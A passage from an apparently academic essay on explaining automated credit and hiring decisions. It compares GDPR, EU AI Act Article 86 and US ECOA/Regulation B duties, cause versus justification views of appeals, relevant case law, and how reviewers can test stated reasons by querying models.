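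An employer that describes a role the system did not play has not explained the system's role, even though Article 86 does not use the word "actually". The requirement to explain the "main elements" is vaguer. As with asking for the main reason, a deployer may be able to defend several different lists. The article is too recent for the Court of Justice to have clarified it.

There is also some doubt about when the right takes effect. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, amended the AI Act. For Annex III systems, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the obligations of the companies that make and use them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation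 Timeline* describes the changes, and the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* identifies the same three sections.

Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and neither account of the postponement includes it. This suggests it kept its original date and now applies. A deployer could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that no system can legally be high-risk until the classification rules apply. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that legislators could have postponed the article if they had wanted to. The applicant's reading fits the timetable better, but the deployer's is plausible enough that the applicant should expect a dispute and also rely on the GDPR if she can.

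According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems placed on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if they are substantially modified afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the exemption extends to Article 86, the Act might never require a bank that kept an old scoring model unchanged to explain its decisions.

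### Principal reasons for refusing credit in the US

The US rules on credit notices apply whether a computer or a human made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, religion, sex and age. It also requires them to give specific reasons in writing when they refuse credit, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit. A lender can include the reasons in its notice or tell the applicant how to get them.

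Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to state the specific, principal reasons for its decision. A lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach its minimum score. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects the passages on accuracy from the regulation's official interpretations, which require the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose such a factor, for example the age of the applicant's car, even if she would not understand how it relates to repaying a loan.

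A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose the main factors that lowered an applicant's credit score, and she can easily mistake these for the reasons she was refused. Suppose Ana's score was lower because she had recently opened several accounts, but her bank refused her because of her income. Her notice could mention both, but listing only the new accounts would not satisfy ECOA, because they were not why the bank refused her.

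According to the CFPB, the notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes. The rules do little to help Ana correct a mistake, because the bank can accurately cite her income as a reason without revealing any of the figures in her file. She would have to get the debt figure some other way.

### From model to reason code

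To turn a model's output into the reasons on the notice, lenders that use machine learning typically calculate an attribution for each input, rank the inputs that counted against the applicant, and convert the top ones into standard phrases called reason codes. Ana's bank might find that income accounts for most of her shortfall compared with all applicants, and report this as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

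The reason can become inaccurate at each step. The attribution method may be unsuitable for the model, as LIME was for the complex models in Blattner and colleagues' tests. The conversion can also lose information, particularly if an input combines several facts. For example, a model might multiply the number of times an applicant has moved house by the number of payments she has missed. Neither "length of residence" nor "missed payments" would fully describe that input. FairPlay, which sells software for testing lending models, argues that lenders will have to break such inputs down to give a clear reason, and that this could deter them from using some inputs at all.

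Even if the bank does all this correctly, it still has to decide which reasons are principal. The ranking depends on the comparison group, and Ana's income ranks first under both groups that US guidance names. The bank could therefore send a notice that mentions only her income and have a good case that it complied with Regulation B, even though the error in her debt took more points off her score than the error in her income.

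US law thus requires lenders to state their reasons accurately, but it does not fully define what counts as a reason. Ana could show that a reason was unlawful if the bank never scored the factor it named. It would be much harder to show that the bank should have named debt instead of income.

### The status of the Bureau's circulars

In 2020 the CFPB acknowledged that it was uncertain how these rules apply to explanation methods. It took a firmer position in Circular 2022-03, which states that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence.

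In an endnote to the circular, the Bureau notes that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. Under this standard, a bank could not defend a reason just because it came from a popular program such as SHAP. It would have to show that the program worked on the bank's own model.

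The following year, the CFPB (2023) issued Circular 2023-03 on whether lenders could rely on its sample checklist when the listed reasons did not accurately describe the decision. The agency answered that ticking a reason is enough only if that reason is specific and indicates a principal reason for the decision, and that a lender may not use a broad or vague reason that obscures the real one (quoted in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

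Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, although the Bureau's page for Circular 2022-03 does not mention the withdrawal. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that they were among 67 documents the Bureau withdrew together while it reviewed its guidance. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the Bureau as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents.

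The duty to give accurate reasons remains after the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars are statements of policy and do not impose legal requirements. The official interpretations of Regulation B still refer to factors "actually considered or scored", and an applicant can quote the interpretations without mentioning either circular.

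She can no longer cite the 2022 endnote on validating explanations as current guidance, so a lender might argue that it complies if it uses a widely accepted explanation method in good faith. That argument does not fit well with the requirement to describe the factors the lender actually scored.

### Who can check whether a reason is accurate

The three sets of rules put different people in a position to compare the stated reason with the system that made the decision.

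| Rules | What must be accurate | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied | Data protection authorities and courts, which can see material that the company claims is secret |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | National authorities and courts, though the article itself sets out no procedure |
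| ECOA and Regulation B | The principal reasons, chosen from factors actually considered or scored | The CFPB, other federal regulators, states, and courts in private lawsuits |

The GDPR offers the clearest way to have someone outside the company examine the system, since a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to an authority or court. A company that instead gives a false but plausible answer might never have to show its model to anyone, because the person would first have to suspect that the answer was wrong and complain. Under the AI Act, there may not yet be an authority to complain to. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that several EU countries have still not appointed the authorities that are supposed to supervise certain AI systems.

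US regulators can examine a lender without waiting for a complaint, which helps catch inaccurate reasons because applicants rarely have grounds to suspect them. But the CFPB is now examining lenders less closely. Hudson Cook's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026) reports that the Bureau will examine lenders only remotely, take less than the usual eight weeks, and focus particularly on members of the armed forces, their families and veterans. It will also stop using disparate impact (a policy's unequal effect on different groups) to decide whether a lender has harmed consumers.

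The Bureau has changed its position on discrimination under ECOA in the same way. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the Bureau has concluded that the Act does not cover unintentional disparate impact. A bank whose model penalises part-time work, as in the earlier example, satisfies the duty to give accurate reasons if it truthfully cites part-time work in its notices. The Bureau would object to the effect on women only if the bank intended it.

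Besides the CFPB, state attorneys general and regulators can enforce federal consumer finance law, and the bank regulators have exclusive authority over banks and credit unions with assets of $10 billion or less. Applicants can also sue. Plainstamp's *CFPB Circular 2023-03 (AI credit decisions)*, a compliance guide that wrongly treats the withdrawn circular as current, lists the remedies in ECOA itself, which include compensation for actual losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages for an individual, and legal costs. In a class action, punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. For a large bank, that cap may be less than the cost of replacing its model. None of these remedies automatically gives the applicant the loan.

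Courts and a regulator took action over the inadequate reasons CK was given, but her case also shows why such cases are difficult to start. The Vienna court could see that something was wrong without examining D&B's system, because D&B had told CK that her credit was very good and the phone company had refused her for bad credit. Ana's letter contains no such contradiction. An income of 30 really is too low for somebody with a debt of 10, so a regulator or judge who compared the letter with her file would find no discrepancy.

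## Whether an appeal should target the cause or the justification

Suppose Ana proves that the bank's letter gave the wrong reason for refusing her a loan. The bank could admit this and still insist that the refusal was right, because nobody with her income and debt should get a loan. Whether that answers her appeal depends on what an appeal is supposed to examine. On the cause view, she is challenging the process that produced the decision. She therefore needs to know the reason that led to the refusal, since a false one leads her to contest something that didn't. On the justification view, she is challenging the decision itself, and the bank must offer a reason good enough to support it, whether or not that reason played any part in the model's calculation.

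The two views correspond to the philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which explain why somebody acted, and normative reasons, which justify the action. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a man who donates blood to get tested for an infection because this is easier than going to his doctor. His wish for the test explains the donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. A model's operative reasons are the nearest equivalent to motivating reasons, since a model has no wishes.

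### The charge of insincerity

Two legal scholars, Babic and Cohen (2023), state the cause view most sharply in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They imagine a prisoner who is refused parole and asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk doesn't know, so he looks through the morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. He tells the prisoner that he was refused for not having one. The pattern is real, but the clerk might equally have found that the successful prisoners had all volunteered for a clean-up project. Campaigners who believed the clerk could waste their effort attacking the judge's reliance on diplomas when she had never considered them.

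Babic and Cohen argue that LIME and SHAP work like the clerk. They call the explanations these programs produce "insincere-by-design" because the program finds a reason consistent with the decision, and the decision-maker presents it as the reason for the decision. They do not mean that the software intends to deceive anyone.

The other main example is a law school whose model combines test scores and grades in a complicated way. LIME explains a rejection with a simple rule that works for that applicant. The same rule might admit somebody else whom the model rejected, in which case LIME needs a different rule to explain her rejection. If the two applicants compare letters, they will see that the school cannot have applied both rules to everybody.

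The comparison with the clerk is unfair in one respect, because LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, while the clerk has only the morning's decisions to go on. Babic and Cohen say that if all the successful prisoners had worn blue T-shirts, an explanation program could not distinguish an explanation based on shirts from one based on diplomas. But a program that changed only the shirt would normally get the same outcome. In the tests on consumer credit by Blattner and colleagues, the best SHAP tools also picked out features that mattered much more than random ones did.

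A decision-maker can also sincerely give different people different reasons. Under the bank's formula, an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 30 scores 120 − 90 = 30, the same as Ana. The bank could sensibly tell him that his debt was the problem and tell her that her income was. Stating a reason as a rule and then not following it, however, is insincere. In an example from Babic and Cohen, a woman tells a man she won't date him because she never goes out with anyone under six feet tall, and a month later he learns that she is seeing somebody who is 5′8″.

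Even a faithful explanation may not give an applicant grounds for appeal. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes models that nobody can understand from models whose rules people can read but cannot make sense of. Knowing how a model works does not show whether its rules are justified, so the paper recommends that developers also document the choices behind the model. If Ana learned that the bank subtracts three points for every thousand of debt, she would know the cause of her low score but not whether subtracting three points was reasonable.

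### The case for examining the justification

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield uses a loan refusal to defend the justification view. According to Babic and Cohen, she argues that a bank that does not know why its model rejected an applicant may give any legitimate reason that fits the applicant's file, such as a low income or a short work history. It may not give the applicant's race, because that would not justify the refusal. Mathilde Cohen had made a similar argument about judges. She accepts that judges may sometimes have to give reasons that really justify the decision, but argues that the law seldom requires those reasons to be the ones that motivated them.

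Babic and Cohen rejected this position for algorithms in 2023, but defended a version of it with Savulescu in 2026. They still think that LIME and SHAP fail to reveal a model's real reasons, and still favour simple models for critical decisions. But they now argue that simple models often can't replace large ones, and that people affected by large models should have a right to a justification instead of an explanation. They point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, because trials and regulators have given them good grounds to trust it.

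On this account, people must do the justifying, because a program that approximates a model does not reliably track moral considerations. Henin and Le Métayer, whom Babic and colleagues cite among researchers trying to put justification into practice, similarly distinguish explanation, which describes the system, from justification, which measures the system's output against an external norm. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) also separate explaining how a decision was made from making it acceptable, and apply the distinction to French university admissions. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that even for contesting a decision, understanding why it is correct is more useful than seeing inside the algorithm.

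Targeting the justification is attractive to an applicant because it moves the burden to the decision-maker. Huang and Grote observe that a person who contests a decision has to detect the error, whereas developers and decision-makers have to show that a model is fit to use. They reserve the word "justification" for the use of the model as a whole. Babic and colleagues extend it to single decisions, so Ana could ask the bank to defend its refusal without first finding what was wrong with it.

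### When the stated reason fails on its merits

The justification view works well if the decision-maker's stated reason proves unsound and it has no other. Suppose the bank writes that Ana's debt is too high for her income. Its lending policy says that debt should not exceed a quarter of income, and her file shows a third. Ana proves that her debt is 6 and her income 33, so the true figure is 18%. Because she meets the bank's own standard, the bank must withdraw the refusal unless it can defend it in some other way. She does not need to know that the model multiplied her debt by three. The bank also cannot defend the refusal by replying that her score was only 30, because it has to justify the score.

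A person can sometimes challenge an outcome even when no reason has been given for it. Babic and colleagues imagine 100 patients waiting for kidneys. An algorithm gives the first 50 places to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the other 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, a Black patient, is number 57. It is hard to see what could justify this order, whatever the algorithm did to produce it. Babic and colleagues acknowledge one possible defence, that the order happened to come from a fair lottery, though they think a lottery is normally the wrong way to allocate organs. That defence depends on how the order was produced, so even here the hospital might have to say something about the cause.

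### When the decision-maker can find another reason

An appeal on the merits gets much harder if the decision-maker is allowed to replace a failed reason with a new one. Once Ana had corrected her income, for example, her bank could cite her debts instead.

A rough calculation shows how little it proves that a bank can find a respectable reason. Suppose it looks at 10 unrelated factors, and being in the worst fifth of applicants on any of them counts as a legitimate ground for refusal. The chance that a given applicant is in the worst fifth on at least one is

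1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

With 20 factors it is about 99%. Real factors overlap, which lowers these figures, but the bank could probably find a reason to refuse most of the people it accepts. A reason that applies equally to successful applicants does not justify treating Ana differently from them.

Babic and colleagues accept that decision-makers can give false justifications, but argue that requiring a justification still checks their power, because other people can examine it. They also object to some changes of reason. In one example, a hospital treats the sickest patients first, finds that this has led it to treat mostly white patients, and switches to treating the poorest first. The resulting group of patients may be racially balanced, but the hospital should disclose the switch and may have to justify it. The same principle would count against a bank that changed its reason each time Ana disproved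 one.

### When the wrong lies in the cause

Some decisions are wrong because of what produced them, even if a good reason was available. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences out of racism and cites their lack of remorse each time. Suppose lack of remorse is a legitimate ground, and each of these defendants really showed none. Each sentence, taken alone, is then properly justified. The sentences are still wrong because the judge never holds a lack of remorse against white defendants.

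Kenji, the job applicant described earlier, has the same problem. His lack of experience might well justify rejecting him, but the model would also have accepted him if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to contest the decision on that basis even if race was not the main reason. US employment law is similar. Since 1991, an employee has been able to establish a violation by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor, even if there were others. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway can avoid paying damages, but it has still broken the law.

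An example meant to support the justification view also shows why a patient may need to know the cause. Babic and colleagues describe an organ-allocation algorithm that is fair and transparent except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system need not lead people to trust it. But a patient with a red sports car learns about the penalty only if somebody reveals the cause. If the hospital could defend her place by citing her age and health, she might never find out.

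Babic and colleagues allow an exception in their comparison with appeals courts. An appeals court normally reviews the reasons a trial judge gave, not what caused her decision, but evidence that she took a bribe would be relevant. They call such exceptions "extreme", but discrimination is a more ordinary complaint, and the law forbids it because of its effect on the decision.

They also reply, more convincingly, that a justification can cover the distribution of outcomes. Anyone who compared the judge's sentences for Black and white defendants would see that her reason was selective. This comparison helps a regulator or a group of defendants with access to many cases, but not a single defendant who knows only his own. It may also miss a model that discriminates against some people in ways that cancel out in the averages.

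### How courts treat the reasons people give

American courts have faced these problems with officials and employers, and have not settled on either view.

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission said that principles of fairness developed by the courts required the refusal. The Supreme Court disagreed, and it would not consider the other grounds that the government's lawyers offered. As Babic and Cohen summarise the rule, a court may uphold an agency's action only on grounds the agency relied on when it acted.

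The rule stops an agency's lawyers from inventing better reasons during the appeal, but it does not guarantee a different result. The Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same decision based on its own experience and powers, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. The managers had disproved the stated reason but still received the same decision, much as Ana did after correcting her income.

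In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision by Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, to ask people in the 2020 census whether they were citizens. Ross said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court accepted that the evidence before him could support asking the question. But internal documents showed that he had wanted to ask it long before the Justice Department requested it, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to make the request. The Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back, though that reason might have been good enough if it had been real. The census went ahead without the question.

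The ruling is hard to reconcile with the view that only the justification matters, since the Court rejected a decision that was adequately justified on paper. But the judgment is narrow. Courts do not normally investigate what officials were thinking without strong evidence of bad faith, and an official is allowed to have other unstated motives as long as the stated reason is genuine.

Employment cases address what happens after a stated reason is disproved. Under the approach from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an employee first presents basic evidence that suggests discrimination, such as being qualified for a job that the employer kept open after rejecting them. The employer must then give a lawful reason for its decision. The employee can then try to show that this reason is a pretext, a cover for the real one.

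In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a Black supervisor at a halfway house had lost his job, supposedly for breaking rules. The trial judge did not believe this, because colleagues had been treated more leniently for equally serious or worse violations. But the judge thought the real reason might have been personal dislike rather than race. The Supreme Court held that disproving an employer's reason allows a court to infer discrimination but does not require it to. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Court added that an employee's basic evidence, together with proof that the employer's reason was false, can be enough to find discrimination.

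### What carries over to models

The rule in *Chenery* would be the easiest to adapt. It binds federal agencies, not private banks, but a legislature or regulator could require a lender to defend a refusal on the grounds in its letter and to make a fresh decision if it wants to use others. Ana would then know what she had to disprove, at least until the bank made a new decision. To prevent an endless series of new decisions, the rule would also need to limit new reasons, for example by requiring the bank to state all its principal reasons at the start.

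The outcome of the census case depended on records of how officials had acted. Comparable evidence for a model would include the bank's messages about which explanation method to adopt, or a log showing that somebody ran the program repeatedly until it stopped mentioning sex. A reviewer can also rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, which no court could do with Ross's decision.

The inference from pretext carries over less well. A false reason is evidence against an employer partly because people usually know why they fired somebody, so one who gives a false reason may be hiding an unlawful one. A bank that relies on a poor explanation program can give a false reason without knowing or hiding anything. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of contested decisions are discriminatory, and that the stated reason is false in 90% of those. If honest decision-makers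 give false reasons 5% of the time, the chance that a decision with a false reason is discriminatory is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

If bad software causes honest decision-makers to give false reasons 40% of the time, the chance falls to 20%.

This would benefit careless banks, because the worse their software was, the less anyone could infer from its mistakes. The better response is to treat the false reason as a fault in itself, as the duties of accuracy in data-protection and credit law already do, and to require the bank to find out what produced the decision. Comparing how the employer treated people who had broken similar rules exposed the false reason in *Hicks*, and a reviewer can compare how the bank treated similar applicants without running into this difficulty.

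### Whether models face a double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that the cause view may demand more from machines than anyone demands from people. When a judge or a loan officer explains a decision, people accept reasons stated in terms of her beliefs and aims, without expecting an account of what happened in her brain. It would therefore be a double standard to insist on seeing the inner workings of an algorithm that makes the same kind of decision.

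People also often reconstruct their reasons after the fact. Babic and colleagues compare the human mind to a black box and note that a judge may be unable to identify what really led to her decision. Babic and Cohen cite a 2011 study by Danziger and colleagues, which found that food breaks affected judges' decisions, and a reply by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard arguing that the study overlooked other factors. Even if a food break did affect a decision, the judge would not mention it in her ruling.

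In their 2023 article, Babic and Cohen argued from the principle that people can be obliged to do only what is possible. Appeals courts rely on the reasons judges write down because judges cannot reliably report their own motives, though review would work much better if they could. The designer of an algorithm, however, can choose a simple model whose rule is also its explanation. Babic and Cohen therefore proposed that decision-makers should use simple models unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. They cited a model with three rules that matched the accuracy of COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, on data from a Florida county.

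This is a good answer where such a model exists, because the decision-maker has then chosen the opacity. It is weaker for the large models that Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) discuss, whose complete reasons they consider inaccessible. If a full account is impossible for both the machine and the judge, the principle excuses its absence equally in both cases.

But an appeal rarely needs a full account of the decision. Ana wants to know whether a different debt figure would have changed the result, and Kenji wants to know whether a different race would have. A bank can find out in seconds by changing that detail and running the model again, however complicated the model is, whereas a judge can't forget a case and decide it again with a defendant of another race. If the model's answers vary at random, the bank will have to run each version several times. It is fair to expect more of the bank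 than of a judge, because the bank can easily run this test and because one model may decide thousands of cases, so a single hidden fault can do far more damage than one official's bias.

A human's stated reason also, in effect, commits the person who gives it to deciding similar cases the same way. If a loan officer tells Ana that she needs an income of 35, and her neighbour comes in the next day with that income and the same debt, the officer will have to approve his loan or explain why his case is different. This can be true even if the officer made up the figure after refusing Ana. An explanation program's output does not create this commitment by itself, so when SHAP reports that income counted most against Ana, the model goes on deciding as it did before.

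### When a stated reason binds the decision-maker

A person can base an appeal on a stated reason, even one written after the decision, if the decision-maker applies it consistently to later and similar cases. The bank would have to refuse other applicants who fell short in the same way, and accept those who met the standard but otherwise matched Ana on every factor it had named. If the bank does this, the stated reason becomes operative, because meeting the standard changes the outcome. The judge who mentions remorse only when sentencing Black defendants fails this condition, as does the law school whose letters contain incompatible rules.

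The reason has to be specific enough that someone could show the bank had broken it. "Income too low" commits the bank to nothing, since it could give Ana that reason whether her income was 33, 35 or 50. "With a debt of 10, we require an income of 35" sets a standard that can be checked against other decisions. If the bank later refuses somebody with those figures and names no other difference, it has either broken its own rule or given Ana a false reason.

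When the model is complicated, keeping a promise that mentions only income and debt will sometimes require the bank to approve someone the model would refuse for another reason. The bank could protect itself by adding "for applicants otherwise identical to you", but with hundreds of inputs there may never be another such applicant, and the promise would then be useful only to Ana. The more cases a stated reason covers, the more it limits what the model may decide. The bank could still change its standard as its costs or losses changed, if it announced the change and applied the new standard to everybody from then on.

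A rule can be applied consistently and still be unacceptable. A bank that penalised part-time work for every applicant would pass a consistency test but still refuse women more often. In that case, an applicant would know the real reason for her refusal and could argue about whether it was justified. But to find out whether the bank had actually followed its stated reason, she would need to know how it treated other applicants, and she has only her own letter.

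## Testing whether a stated reason drove the decision

To test whether a stated reason drove a decision, somebody can change that factor and see whether the outcome changes. Few people can do this. Applicants normally have only their letters. A regulator may be able to run the model on files it chooses, and a court can sometimes order the bank to hand over its code and records.

### With only the letters

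Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an online decision system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames something else, such as their white shoes. They assume that every explanation works as a rule, so "you have white shoes" means nobody in white shoes gets in. The customer can check that his own case fits the rule, but not whether the bouncer applies it to anyone else.

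A dishonest bank could exploit this. Suppose it refuses Ana with a model that uses her sex. It can then invent a second model that ignores sex but also refuses her, and explain that one instead. Such a model always exists, because a rule that refuses only Ana would be enough. In fact, half of all yes-or-no models that ignore sex would refuse her, because each has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two refuses Ana.

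Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that a person who has only one decision and one explanation cannot detect a lie. Their proof assumes that the liar is careful and that the person knows nothing else. CK, the Austrian phone customer, could point to a contradiction of the kind a careful bank would avoid.

Comparing a decision with another person's can reveal that the stated reason is false. For example, if a club turns one customer away for wearing white shoes but admits another who is wearing them, the shoes cannot have been the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan define an "incoherent pair" as two people who match on every legitimate feature but get different decisions. Such pairs exist whenever a model uses a forbidden feature, and only then.

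The bank may reply that it updated its model between the two decisions. If the model uses hundreds of inputs but the bank's letters list only four reasons, the bank can also say that the applicants differed on something lawful that it had no room to mention.

Applicants could pool many letters, perhaps with the help of a campaign group. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many they would need. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model's decisions for everyone within a region around the applicant. For example, Ana's bank could truthfully write that it refuses everyone with an income of at most 32 and a debt of at least 9. The campaigners would look for other people in that region and check whether the bank refused them too.

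Halving the region's share of applicants roughly doubles the number of letters needed. If Ana's region contains 2% of applicants, a pool of 500 people will include about ten of them. Even if the bank refused all ten, the rule could still be wrong for a quarter of the people it covers, because with that error rate, ten refusals in a row would happen about 6% of the time. If the region contains one applicant in a million, the pool will probably include nobody who can test the rule.

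Regions can become extremely small when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset in which any explanation that uses a straight-line formula must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or cover at most

3^(1 − d)

of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is fewer than one person in a billion. They designed this example to be difficult, and real lending data may be easier. They accept that pooling can work for explanations that give explicit ranges, like the one in Ana's example, if the data have few dimensions. But they conclude that groups of users will never be able to verify explanations of typical modern models from decisions and explanations alone.

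Their framework does not cover SHAP, because a SHAP value does not specify a region or a rule. If Ana's letter stated that income accounted for 30 points of her shortfall, no other applicant's outcome could contradict it. The campaigners would also need data from people the bank accepted, who have less reason to take part and may never have received an explanation. Even if the pooled explanations passed every check, they could still be misleading in other ways, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

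### With the ability to run the model

A reviewer with query access can submit any file and see the decision without seeing the code. She can test "income too low" by raising Ana's income and changing nothing else. The refusal turns into an approval at 35, so income was an operative reason. She can also keep the income at 30 and replace Ana's debt with other applicants' debts. The model approves Ana whenever the debt is below about 6.7, so debt mattered too.

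The two tests can give four combinations of results:

| Change the stated factor | Keep it and vary the rest | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Always refused | The stated reason was enough for a refusal |
| Approved | Sometimes approved | The reason was real, but other factors contributed |
| Refused | Always refused | The reason was enough, but so was something else |
| Refused | Sometimes approved | The reason was minor or false, or matters only in combination |

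The third row shows why a reviewer should not reject a reason just because changing it had no effect. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy and anyone with an income below 20. If an applicant has both problems and the reviewer removes only the bankruptcy, the bank would still refuse her. The reviewer has to change both factors together to see that each was enough for a refusal. With hundreds of inputs, the reviewer cannot try every combination, so finding no effect is usually less conclusive than finding one.

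She also has to choose realistic values. A file for a 22-year-old with 15 years of work experience may get a strange result that reveals little about real applicants. Taking replacement values from real files helps, though combining values from different people can still describe someone who couldn't exist.

A counterfactual is easier to test. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) point out in *XAudit* that one query is enough to check whether the stated change reverses the decision. If the bank claims that an income of 35 would have got Ana the loan, the reviewer enters 35 and checks the result. A claim that this was the smallest sufficient change is harder to check. The reviewer can try random files closer to Ana's, and finding one that the model accepts disproves the claim, but she can't prove it this way because she may have missed one.

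The reviewer can also test a factor the letter does not mention. If she changes only the entry for sex in Ana's file and the decision changes, sex affected this decision, whatever reason the bank gave. If the decision stays the same, that entry did not decide the case by itself. The model could still disadvantage women through a related factor, such as part-time work, which the reviewer left unchanged.

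Clearing the whole system takes many more queries. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status as forbidden features. They replaced these entries in 50 people's files with those of the other 49. Changing all four at once altered 4.25% of decisions, while changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27%. If a change alters a share p of decisions, the number of independent pairs needed to find at least one with a given level of confidence is

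ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

For 99% confidence, the formula gives between 107 and 1,704 pairs, depending on the feature. Le Merrer and Trédan report 160 to 2,555, but those figures correspond to 99.9% confidence. A regulator could easily run this many queries, but a bank could block an applicant who tried to through its website.

A language model may decide the same file differently on different runs, so the reviewer has to run each version of the file repeatedly. Suppose a model refuses Ana's file 70% of the time whether or not it mentions her religion. If the reviewer runs each version once, the two decisions will differ 42% of the time by chance. If she runs each version 50 times and gets 35 refusals when the file mentions Ana's religion and 15 when it doesn't, chance is a very unlikely explanation. This would show that mentioning her religion affects the probability of refusal, but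 not that it caused the refusal Ana received. The reviewer also needs the same model, instructions and settings that the bank used for Ana's decision, because a newer model might behave differently.

These tests assume that the reviewer is querying the model that made the real decisions. Yadav and colleagues warn that an auditor cannot detect a company that answers every query with a different model. They suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. The reviewer could also submit old files whose outcomes she knows and check whether the model reproduces them. If a substitute model agreed with the real one on 95% of applicants, it would reproduce all 100 of 100 randomly chosen decisions only 0.6% of the time.

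### Whether the reviewer should ignore the explanation

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are redundant once a reviewer can query the model. She needs query access to check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, and with that access she can test the model directly for discrimination, using her own data and measures of fairness. The bank has no interest in giving explanations that reveal discrimination, so its explanations are a poor guide to where she should look. Bordt and colleagues claim only that the bank's explanations add nothing to queries, not that queries can reveal everything that matters legally.

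Explanations can make testing faster. Yadav and colleagues studied how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model uses a particular feature. One query is enough if the model is linear and the company truthfully reports the nearest counterfactual, which is the closest file by straight-line distance that would get the opposite decision. For Ana, the nearest accepted file has about 1.54 more income and 2.31 less debt. These changes are in the ratio 2 to 3, the same as the weights in the bank's formula. If the formula had also given weight to her sex, the nearest accepted file would have differed in that entry too, provided the search was allowed to change it.

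They also tested decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of questions about the applicant. Each explanation listed the questions on the applicant's path through the tree. On three datasets, an auditor using these explanations needed an average of 2 to 54 queries to find a chosen feature, compared with 9 to 905 for random testing. In the largest tree trained on credit-card data, finding the feature "sex" took an average of 54 queries instead of 905.

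Explanations reduce the number of queries only if they are truthful, and a reviewer who could rely on that would have less need to test them. Yadav and colleagues advise an auditor who suspects dishonesty not to use explanations that give ranges, because verifying them can take more queries than testing the model. If changing a feature alters 5% of decisions, random testing needs on the order of 20 pairs to find the effect, while checking the accuracy of the stated range to within 5% needs on the order of 400 samples.

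An explanation commits the bank to a claim. If the bank tells Ana that an income of 35 would have got her the loan, the reviewer can check this with a single query. A general test for discrimination would not reveal whether the claim was true. Its accuracy matters even if the model is fair, because Ana might rely on it and spend a year raising her income, and because European and American law both require certain explanations to be accurate.

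Bordt and colleagues are therefore right that a reviewer searching for hidden grounds should choose the factors herself. But to judge whether the bank told Ana the truth, the reviewer needs to know what reasons it gave.

### Models built to behave differently under test

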